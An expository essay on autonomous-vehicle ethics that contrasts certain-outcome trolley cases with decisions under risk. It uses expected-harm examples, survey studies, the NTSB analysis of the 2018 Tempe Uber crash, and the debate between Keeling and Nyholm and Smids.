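# Reasoning About Uncertain and Known Outcomes in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars

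## Known and uncertain outcomes in the ethics of self-driving cars

A self-driving car is driven by software, with no human ready to intervene. Most academic papers call it an "autonomous vehicle". Such cars already carry passengers. In August 2023, Cruise and Waymo gained full approval to run paid taxis in San Francisco at all hours without safety drivers. Krügel (2024) recounts in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that Cruise lost its licence two months later, after one of its taxis ran over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres.

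Better engineering will reduce crashes but probably not end them. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) argued that self-driving cars would occasionally crash even if every sensor and algorithm worked perfectly. He also pointed out that a train can only speed up or slow down, whereas a self-driving car can predict several paths and take the one with the least damage or the lowest chance of a collision. The path it takes affects who is put in danger, so how the car chooses is a moral question.

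Much of the debate about that method has borrowed from the trolley problem, a philosophical example about a runaway tram in which every outcome is known beforehand. On a real road, the software can only estimate what is in front of the car, what that object will do next and how bad a collision would be.

### The switch case

The British philosopher Foot (1967) introduced the tram case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a tram cannot stop it and can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram is certain to kill anyone in its way. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She was puzzled by another case, in which a judge could stop rioters from killing five hostages by framing and executing an innocent man. Most people are appalled by this, even though it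 would also kill one person instead of five. Foot answered that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver must injure somebody whatever he does, while the judge would injure one person in order to help others.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a bystander, in what is now the standard switch case. The trolley's brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. The bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from five workmen and onto a spur, where it will kill one. Thomson thought that the bystander may do so, but that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. She used "the trolley problem" to mean the question of why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not. The name now covers the general question of when it is permissible to kill fewer people to save more.

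Thomson stipulates many of the facts in her cases. The bystander has two options, each with a known result, and nobody on the tracks is to blame for being there. Her surgeon is so skilled that the organs he transplants always take. According to Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, when students ask whether the bystander would go to prison, philosophy teachers usually tell them to set that question aside. These simplifications help isolate the reasons for a verdict. If two cases match in the number of deaths and in how certain those deaths are, any difference in the verdict must come from something else.

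Foot acknowledged that the lone workman's death would rarely be certain in practice, since he might manage to hold on to the tunnel wall while the tram went past. She set this aside because she wanted to know whether aiming at a death is morally different from merely foreseeing it, and a difference in probability would have spoiled the test. That reason is specific to her question, and someone designing a car faces a different question.

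### From tracks to roads

According to *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018), papers on crashing self-driving cars began to appear in philosophy and ethics journals in 2014, and newspapers took up the comparison with the trolley problem around 2015. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes how writers adapt the problem by replacing the trolley with a car, the bystander with the car's software, and the track with a road hemmed in by a tunnel or a drop. In Goodall's own version, a child runs out in front of a tunnel, too close for the car to stop in time. The car can stay on course and probably kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016), a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, and whoever it hits is certain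 to die.

Goodall suspects that journalists liked such cases because they were familiar and stark, with certain outcomes and obvious moral stakes. The cases also raised a practical question, because the software needs some rule for emergencies. Handing control back to a person often will not work. Lin cites simulator experiments in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain a grasp of the situation, while a typical accident allows one or two. Braking hard is not always safest either, for instance on a wet road with another car close behind. The switch case seemed a quick way to test a rule, and Goodall defends that use despite his doubts about the trolley problem. Suppose a car programmed to "always maximise overall safety" must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. It would hit the rider with the helmet every time, which many people would call unfair.

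### The two surveys that made the approach famous

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved, and the share rose as more lives were at stake.

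In the third survey, participants imagined themselves in the car with another person, in some versions a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on the whole, but when asked how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them and a relative to minimise casualties, they gave a median answer of 19 on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if ten or twenty pedestrians died as a result. People approved of the self-sacrificing car and were glad for others to have it, but did not want it for themselves. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without government rules requiring such sacrifices and 21 with them. The three researchers worried that a mandate could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

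Something similar happened outside the laboratory in 2016, when a Mercedes representative told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. He retracted the statement after an outcry. Nyholm guesses that the people who complained did not see themselves as future Mercedes owners.

The gap in the surveys is large, but it is based on how likely people said they were to buy a car that was not available. The questions also asked them to imagine certain death as the car's occupant, whereas a real buyer would face a very small chance of ever being in such a crash. We cannot tell from these answers how much of the gap would remain if the questions reflected that small chance. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios contained no uncertainty about outcomes. As an example of a question that involves uncertainty, they asked whether a car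 may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle because the car's passenger is more likely to survive than the rider, but they did not answer it.

The second survey, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), was far larger. It collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a game-like website saw drawings of a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 scenarios. One was entirely random, and the other twelve included two for each of six contrasts: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The software also randomly varied who would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

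Three preferences stood out: sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers measured each one as the difference between the probabilities of sparing one type of character and the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. For age the difference was 0.49, which means the young were spared about three times in four, since one group always dies. The preferences varied in strength by region, and the one for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. That preference also conflicts with the 2017 guidelines of a German ethics commission, which ruled out any distinction by age.

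Awad and colleagues conceded that their forty million answers were not a representative sample, because the participants chose themselves. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, replied that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the trolley-type format. The most important limit here is that the car in every scenario recognised each character and predicted each death with 100% certainty. Awad and colleagues called this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

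### Certainty, risk, ambiguity and expected harm

*Certainty* means that the chooser knows the outcome of each available action. For example, a car might be stopped at a lowered barrier in an empty car park, where it will hit nothing if it waits and will break the barrier if it drives on. *Uncertainty* covers any choice in which the chooser does not know the outcome of at least one action.

*Risk* is uncertainty in which someone can state or estimate the probabilities. In an example of Goodall's, the software estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the blind spot is clear. If the 70% assumes that she is there, the chance of someone running out is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, against a 2% chance of a hidden vehicle in the next lane. These probabilities favour changing lanes, but they are not enough to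 decide the matter because they don't measure how bad each collision would be.

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown. Suppose a mattress is flapping on the roof of the van in front, and the self-driving car's manufacturer has no record of how often such loads come loose. An engineer can still assign a probability, but it will be a guess. Some studies use the word "uncertainty" only for this situation and contrast it with risk.

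*Expected harm* brings in severity, which is how much harm a collision does if it happens. For each possible outcome of an action, multiply the probability by the severity, then add up the results:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Lin imagines a car on a cliff road that meets a school bus partly in the car's lane. The bus carries 28 children and a driver, and the car has one occupant, for a total of 30 people. If the car brakes and hits the bus, and each person then has a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected harm is 10 deaths. If the car drives off the cliff, its occupant is certain to die, so the expected harm is 1 death. The two options would have equal expected harm if each person's chance of dying in the collision were one in thirty. The collision might kill nobody or all 30 people, so an expected harm of 10 is not a forecast that ten will die.

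Engineers often call this quantity "risk", and the habit causes real misunderstanding. In everyday speech, as Goodall notes, a risk is an unwanted event, its cause or its probability. In formal risk analysis it is probability times severity. He reproduces a table from a patent awarded to Google, about a car stuck behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. The car could move left for a better view, at some cost. These are four of the table's seven rows:

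| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses the view from a camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |

The magnitudes are only illustrative, but hitting a pedestrian and losing a camera view carry the same "risk" in the engineer's sense, even though hitting a pedestrian is ten thousand times less probable. A reader who takes "risk" to mean probability will badly misread such a table.

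### A policy set in advance

A driver who swerves into a ditch to avoid a small animal has had no time to think, and people tend to forgive the mistake. Lin argues that programmers and manufacturers cannot claim the same excuse, because they make their decisions without urgent time pressure. Goodall adds that they may write the logic years before the crash. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), he writes that this logic may consist of explicit instructions, behaviour the software has learned from data, or a mixture of the two.

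Any design decision for a self-driving car is a policy. Designers cannot know which streets or pedestrians the car will encounter, so they decide how it should respond to a whole class of situations. The car then applies that response based on its estimate of the situation it is in. There is therefore uncertainty on the road as well as during design, because the sensors may be wrong about the case at hand.

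Such a policy also governs driving that seems to involve no risk. Krügel gives the example of a car beside a cycle lane. Driving closer to the lane makes the car more likely to hit a cyclist, while driving further away makes it more likely to meet oncoming traffic. The difference is negligible on any one trip. But if moving a few centimetres closer added a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting a cyclist on each pass, a billion passes would lead to about a hundred extra collisions. Azim Shariff, who worked on both surveys, told Inside Science that over millions or billions of such situations either more cyclists or more passengers will die, and called this "the statistical trolley problem". The designer can foresee that people will die but not who they will be.

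Three questions remain. The first is what uncertainty changes in a moral choice. Verdicts about known deaths may carry over to chances of death, or the two may be different kinds of choice, as Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016. The second is how well people reason with probabilities, especially ones as small as those on an ordinary road. The third is what the people who must write the policy, or those who must judge it after a crash, can learn from surveys about risk.

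## Setting out what the car knows, estimates and does not know

Anyone comparing two manoeuvres under uncertainty first has to specify the actions open to the car, the possible states of the world, the outcome of each action in each state, the probabilities, and the people who bear each risk. Thomson supplies all of this in the switch case. A car's software has to estimate most of it, and a mistake in any part can change which action looks best.

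### A person or an empty bag

Take an invented example. A self-driving car is approaching a dark shape in its lane. The software gives a probability of 0.2 that the shape is a person, and otherwise it is an empty bag. A motorist is following the car, and a cyclist is riding beside it. The car has three options:

- It can hold its course. This kills a person ahead with probability 0.9, but it harms nobody if the object is a bag.
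- It can brake in its lane. This kills a person ahead with probability 0.1. Whatever the object is, it also kills the following motorist with probability 0.01.
- It can swerve. This misses the object but kills the cyclist with probability 0.05.

| Action | Expected deaths if the object is a person | Expected deaths if it is a bag | Expected deaths given a 0.2 chance of a person | Who bears the risk |
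|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 | Person ahead |
| Brake | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Person ahead (0.02) and following motorist (0.01) |
| Swerve | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Cyclist |

The fourth column is the sum of the second column weighted by 0.2 and the third weighted by 0.8. For braking, this is 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.03, the lowest of the three figures. Braking is therefore best if the aim is to minimize expected harm, though other rules would give more weight to the last column.

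Yet braking would be the wrong choice if the car knew what the object was. Swerving would be best if the object were certainly a person, with 0.05 expected deaths against 0.11 for braking, and holding course would be best if it were certainly a bag, because that would harm nobody. If a designer made the car do what is best in the likelier of these two cases, it would hold its course, since a bag is four times as likely as a person, and the expected deaths would be six times as high as with braking.

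If p is the probability of a person, which the software estimates at 0.2, expected deaths are 0.9p for holding course, 0.1p + 0.01 for braking and 0.05 for swerving. Braking causes fewer expected deaths than holding course when p is above 0.0125, and fewer than swerving when p is below 0.4. The software's estimate could therefore be sixteen times too high, or half what it should be, before another action became better.

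At the lower limit, where p is 0.0125, the object is a bag 79 times out of 80, so a car that follows this rule will often brake for a bag. Given these numbers, the rule is still right, because making the car wait for stronger evidence would prevent these false alarms but increase the expected number of deaths.

The result is more sensitive to some of the other numbers. If the motorist were following so closely that braking had a 0.04 probability of killing them, braking would mean 0.06 expected deaths, and swerving would be best. The choice could also change if the car could identify the object before acting. It would then swerve for a person and hold course for a bag, which would reduce expected deaths to 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. A second look is therefore worth taking only if the car still has enough distance to brake afterwards.

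### Where the uncertainty comes from

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, describe harm as the end of a chain of events in which a car behaves dangerously, somebody is close enough to get hurt, and nobody controls the situation in time. The probability of harm depends on each of these events. They conclude that designers can reduce the risk of automated driving but never eliminate it, and that extreme caution reduces the mobility a car provides.

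The car first has to detect the objects around it, but its sensors can miss some and report others that do not exist. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, points out that a car's sensors view a crowd from the side, so if they detect two people on the pavement, it may be impossible to tell whether a third is standing behind them. The car may therefore have to estimate even how many people are at risk.

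The software then classifies the object, for instance as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. It needs the label to estimate how bad a collision would be and to predict where the object will go next, since vehicles usually follow lanes while pedestrians can stop or turn round. Prediction remains uncertain even when the label is right. In one of Davnall's examples, schoolchildren have run into the road. If the car swerves towards the pavement to avoid them, they may jump back into its new path.

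The car's own movement is uncertain too, since braking and steering depend on how well the tyres grip that stretch of road. The severity of any injury is also uncertain. Davnall quotes research by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that a pedestrian's risk of dying is more than twice as high in an impact at 50 km/h as at 40 km/h, and more than five times as high as at 30 km/h. These figures are averages, and a frail person may die in a collision that an athletic one would survive. A camera cannot reliably tell the two apart when they are wearing ordinary clothes.

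Finally, the probability estimates may be wrong. Estimates are well *calibrated* if they match how often things happen. For example, if the software gives each of many objects a 0.2 chance of being a person, about one in five should turn out to be people. Software might be well calibrated by day but badly calibrated at night, and every car that ran it would repeat the error. There may also be too few comparable cases to check the estimates, which is the situation of ambiguity. The range from 0.0125 to 0.4 is useful here because a designer who cannot defend the exact figure of 0.2 may still be able to defend the claim that the true probability is within that range.

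### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, so the car was not fully self-driving. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the software had recorded.

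Detection was early. The car's radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. After that, the software kept changing its classification:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
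| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

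The predictions changed because they depended on the labels. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the label changed. The woman walked across the road for more than five seconds, but each time her label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had already recorded for her.

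The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The right label alone would not have been enough, because the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it had continually tracked someone as a pedestrian and measured their speed. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. In the terms of the worked example, Uber had left a foreseeable state of the world off the list, and better probabilities for the remaining states could not have made up for that.

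The changing labels need not have mattered so much. A car should avoid hitting a person, a bicycle or another vehicle, so the software could have decided to slow down without knowing which of these the object was. To make that decision, it had to estimate whether the object would enter the car's lane, and the best evidence for that was the object's earlier positions, which the software threw away.

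The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than a set limit of 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. The car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake as hard as the limit allowed to make the impact less severe.

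Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. Sudden braking endangers people behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times between September 2016 and the crash, although the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms. The delay was an attempt to get better information before acting. But the car was travelling at about 19 metres a second, and the operator who was supposed to make the delay safe was not watching the road.

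The rule against braking hard once a collision was unavoidable is harder to defend, because it accounts for whether a collision happens but not how severe it is. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It then ran the sensor data from Tempe through the new version. Uber told the NTSB that the new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself and already knew how the crash had unfolded.

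Volvo also simulated what its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off, would have done. In the simulations, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB notes that the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

### Measuring risk from both sides

A planner that counted severity as well as probability would have registered the benefit of a slower impact in Tempe. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, propose such a measure. They define risk as the *expected severity* of a collision:

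risk = ∫ severity(z) × probability density(z) dz

Here z is one combination of the other road user's position, direction and speed, and the integral covers every combination in which the two vehicles would overlap. The integral is the expected harm formula applied to a continuous range of possible collisions. Suppose a car has a 2% chance of hitting another vehicle's door, with a severity of 50 on some scale, and a 4% chance of bumping it from behind, with a severity of 5. The expected severity is 0.02 × 50 + 0.04 × 5, or 1.2. If every collision were equally severe, the measure would be the probability of a collision multiplied by a constant.

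It is difficult to compute this fast enough to steer by. Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles, such as one each for the front, middle and rear. Each pair of circles has its own severity function, so hitting a door can count as worse than hitting a bumper. When several pairs overlap, the method averages their severities. The circles extend beyond the vehicles' outlines, so the method tends to overstate the probability of a collision. It also assumes that the car knows its own position and speed exactly, which leaves out one of the sources of uncertainty above.

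Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) apply the measure to ethics in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. They argue that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. A collision between a car and a bicycle will usually injure the cyclist far more than the car's passengers. Road users may also differ in what they can see. A self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may see that driver clearly, while the driver does not know that the car is about to cut in.

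They compared three versions of a motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. The egoistic version minimised the risk from the car's own perspective, and the altruistic version minimised it from everyone else's. The collective version minimised the average of the two. Each version was also designed to keep the car close to its intended path and speed. At one T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the other two waited for it to pass.

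The team ran 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions and the rest involved merging or motorway traffic. Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

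These percentages refer to a "risk cost", which adds up the expected severities over the period for which the car is planning, and not to crashes or deaths. They also have different starting points, and 8% of a large risk can be more than 22% of a small one. The average risk across both sides is more informative. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that the collective planner did at least as well as the egoistic one on that measure, which is partly to be expected because the collective planner minimises that average.

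The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, whereas real drivers brake or make room. Only 65 scenarios came from recorded traffic. The team set by hand how uncertain other people were about the car's movements, and used the same value for everyone in a scene. The severity model used kinetic energy and ignored the angle between the vehicles. The prediction software often produced forecasts that were physically impossible and understated the uncertainty in the first moments, so the team replaced the worst of them with a simple projection of current speed and turning. The study therefore gives good reason to think that a planner can lower the risk to some road users by more than it raises the risk to others, but the exact percentages are unlikely to hold on real roads.

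It is also unclear how to measure risk from someone else's perspective. When a driver has not noticed the car, the driver's uncertainty can raise the measured risk even if a collision is no more likely. The same problem arises in the bag example. The car estimates that braking gives the person ahead a 0.02 chance of death, because it puts a low probability on anyone being there. But a person lying in the road knows that they are not a bag, so for them the chance is 0.1. Both figures are correct given what each side knows, and a designer who wants to limit individual risk has to decide which to use.

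### Whether the car should simply brake

A simple rule is attractive when so much is uncertain. Davnall argues that if a well-maintained car will hit something whether or not it swerves, and neither object is another vehicle on the road, it should always brake as hard as it can in a straight line. People also tend to favour this default in surveys.

A rolling tyre grips better than a sliding one, but it can take only so much force before it starts to slide. Braking and steering both use up that grip. If an obstacle is too close for the car to stop, avoiding it takes a sharp turn, which leaves less grip for braking. The car will then either hit something at a higher speed or skid. A skidding car is harder for others to avoid, and it may spin and take the impact on its side. Davnall cites a driver's risk of death at an impact speed of 30 mph as 3% in a frontal collision and 25% in a side impact.

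Swerving might still be justified if the object ahead mattered much more than the one to the side. To know this, the car would have to count people it could not see and judge how vulnerable they were. It would also have to measure the kerb, the verge and the grip of the road. It could get some of the information that trolley cases supply, such as a pedestrian's criminal record, only from databases, and it would have to collect this information about everyone nearby at all times. Davnall concludes that the car will never have enough reliable information to justify the extra risk of swerving.

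The Tempe crash supports part of this. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the woman. The plan depended on a prediction that she was standing still, but she was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was unworkable. Braking would have reduced the speed of the impact whatever she did next.

But the argument does not show that braking is *always* least risky. The forces of braking and turning act at right angles, so they combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. In the ideal case, a car that uses half of its grip to turn still has about 87% available for braking. A very sharp swerve leaves much less, but a slight change of direction may reduce braking only a little.

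Davnall also says that the car must be sure a swerve will work, although the result of braking is uncertain too. Comparing expected harm does not require certainty about either. In the worked example, where there is certainly a person ahead, braking is better only if swerving would cause more than 0.11 expected deaths. The danger of a skid may often raise the figure above 0.11, but this depends on the road, the speed and who is nearby.

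Traffic behind the car raises a further difficulty, which Davnall does not resolve. She imagines a tarpaulin that blows into the car's path while a large truck is close behind. Based on the outcomes, the car should not brake so hard that the truck hits it. But gentler braking is safe only if the car's classification of the object as a tarpaulin is reliable, which brings back the problem of the person and the bag. She thinks a general policy of hard braking may still be best, because the same software has to work in every car, but she calls her case for this incomplete. She quotes Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, who said the answer was "almost always" to slam on the brakes, a claim that is easier to defend than "always".

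Another reply is that braking hard is the right rule for emergencies but does not settle the ethical question. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 9 metres ahead of a car that brakes instantly at 7 metres per second squared, about the limit that Uber had set. From 40 km/h, the car stops just in time. From 50 km/h, it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. The car follows the rule in both cases, and the outcomes differ because of the speed that the software chose before the emergency. Davnall herself suggests that cars should drive more slowly where lanes are narrow or bends are sharp.

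Lane position works in the same way, as in Krügel's example of the cycle lane, and so does following distance. A larger gap to the vehicle in front lets the car brake more gently, which gives the driver behind more time to react. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) gives another everyday example, a crosswalk that the car cannot see clearly. Slowing down reduces the risk to anyone who might be about to cross but delays the traffic.

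They also asked 18 specialists in automated driving about a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting, and the opposite lane is empty for the moment, but crossing the solid double lines to enter it is illegal. The specialists consistently put safety first, but they were more flexible about the traffic rules. The car has to make decisions that a rule for emergency braking doesn't cover: how much room to give the cyclist, whether to enter the opposite lane when it cannot see far enough ahead to be sure of passing safely, and how long its passenger should wait.

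## Checking whether a verdict about known outcomes holds under uncertainty

A designer who has listed the car's actions, with their probabilities and severities, still needs a moral standard for choosing between them. One possible standard is the verdict on the switch case, where most people agree that the bystander may turn the trolley towards the one person. That verdict is about certain deaths, whereas the car's actions carry chances of death, and several writers think this difference makes the verdict close to useless for cars.

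### The objection from uncertainty

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, base their objection on a case in which an oncoming truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can stay where it is, or swerve onto the pavement and hit an elderly pedestrian. This outline resembles the switch case, but with more details filled in, the choice is between two sets of chances. The software has no information about the truck's load, so it cannot determine the truck's weight. The truck's driver may steer back, or brake half a second before the impact. The passengers' chances depend on their age, their health and whether they are wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian may step out of the way.

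Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. They argue that the two sets of concepts support different inferences, and that a risk of harm differs in kind from a harm because it concerns what could happen, even if it never does. Risk also raises questions that never come up in trolley cases, such as why it might be wrong to endanger someone who ends up unhurt. For example, they suggest that many people would think it wrong to hit the pedestrian if he were certain to die, but right to impose a 1% chance of death on him to save the five, a judgement that trolley cases never require.

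The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Nyholm and Smids quote, similarly objected in 2012 that trolley cases leave out the uncertainty that complicates most real decisions about human lives. Goodall noted in 2016 that the person choosing in a trolley case has only two extreme options, whereas a car approaching a child at a tunnel could swerve as far as the wall allows, in case the child moves. JafariNaimi's *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2017) criticised the utilitarian framing of the whole debate. In a passage that Nyholm quotes, she says that real ethical situations involve deep uncertainty, so a principle that seems to solve an experimental scenario may not work in a similar real one.

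The legal scholar Barbara Fried went further in *What does matter?* (2012), arguing that principles drawn from trolley cases cannot settle when it is permissible to do useful things, such as driving, that put unidentified people at some risk. Outside crime, such activities cause almost all the harm that people do to others. If Fried is right, those principles have marginal significance at best.

The dispute is about whether we can infer a verdict about uncertain outcomes from a verdict about known ones, not about thought experiments as such. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a philosopher can write the probabilities into a thought experiment, for instance by giving the switch an 80% chance of working. Nyholm and Smids's pedestrian case is a thought experiment of this sort. People may well answer such cases differently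 from ones with known outcomes, as the psychologists Katherine Kortenkamp and Colleen Moore found in a 2014 experiment that Nautilus' *It's Time to Retire the Trolley Problem* describes.

### Keeling's reply

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley cases as idealisations. The ideal gas law assumes that the particles of a gas take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law accurately relates the pressure, volume and temperature of many real gases. Keeling thinks trolley cases can be useful in the same way. They isolate one feature of an act, such as whether it kills someone or lets them die, so that we can see if that feature affects the act's permissibility.

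In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case he will hit and kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. If only harm mattered, the car would be morally required to ram him. Keeling finds this too demanding and concludes that something besides harm must count. The case is fanciful, but it is a fair test of the claim that only harm matters, and it needs no probabilities.

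Keeling uses the standard model of decision theory to show where probabilities come in. The car is unsure which of several possible worlds is actual. For example, a pedestrian might step into the road in one world and stay on the kerb in another. Each action has an outcome in each world. A utility function gives every outcome a number for its moral value, and the car's credence in a world is the probability it assigns to that world being actual. The best-known rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated like expected harm but with utilities in place of severities.

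An outcome in this model can include how people died as well as how many, so the utility function can treat killing a pedestrian as worse than letting one die. Keeling argues that trolley cases are relevant only to the utility function. Under risk, we must also combine utilities across worlds, but we need to settle what utility is before it makes sense to discuss *expected* utility.

This handles Nyholm and Smids's pedestrian case rather well. Suppose that the five passengers will certainly die unless the car swerves, and that killing someone is ten times as bad as letting someone die. If swerving is certain to kill the pedestrian, it counts as 10 against 5, so the car should not swerve. If the chance of killing him is 10%, swerving counts as 1 against 5, and if the chance is 1%, it counts as 0.1, so the car should swerve in both cases. At 50%, the two options are equally bad. A person can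 therefore condemn the certain killing and accept the small risk by the same standard. The certain case is the one where the probability is 100%, so it is hard to see how it differs in kind from the others.

But the answer at 1% depends heavily on the assumption that killing is ten times as bad as letting die, and any ratio above five would make the certain killing wrong. If killing were 1,000 times as bad, a 1% chance of killing the pedestrian would count as 10 against 5, and the car should stay in its lane. So we cannot tell whether the 1% risk is wrong just from knowing that the certain killing is wrong.

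The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nyholm and Smids oppose a *strong* analogy and accept that trolley cases may serve theoretical purposes. Looking back in 2023, Nyholm thought the comparison was almost bound to be useful, if only because working out the differences clarifies what matters for cars. Keeling accepts that trolley cases cannot provide the entire answer, but neither side specifies how much of it they leave out.

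### What a ranking of known outcomes leaves open

Two hypothetical people, Ada and Ben, agree that one death is worse than none and that five are worse than one. Ada gives these outcomes (no deaths, one death and five deaths) a badness of 0, 1 and 5, because she counts every death equally. Ben gives them 0, 1 and 2, perhaps because he thinks the worst thing about a crash is that it kills anyone at all, and that further deaths add less.

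In the switch case, both would turn the trolley towards the one person. Now suppose a car must either cause one certain death or take a 30% chance of causing five deaths, with a 70% chance that nobody dies.

| | Badness of one certain death | Badness of a 30% chance of five deaths | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | One certain death |
| Ben | 1 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | The 30% chance |

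Ada would be indifferent if the chance of five deaths were 20%, and Ben would be if it were 50%, so they disagree at every probability in between. Asking them about more switch cases with these outcomes would not reveal the disagreement, because their answers would depend only on which outcome they think is worse, and they agree about that.

Their shared ranking is *ordinal*, meaning it orders the outcomes without measuring the gaps between them, while their numbers are *cardinal*, meaning the sizes of the gaps count too. Keeling's model needs cardinal utilities, and he assumes them from the start. His comparison with gases supports his case less here than it first appears. Under the ideal gas law, doubling the absolute temperature at constant volume doubles the pressure. A trolley verdict is more like knowing that pressure rises with temperature, but not by how much.

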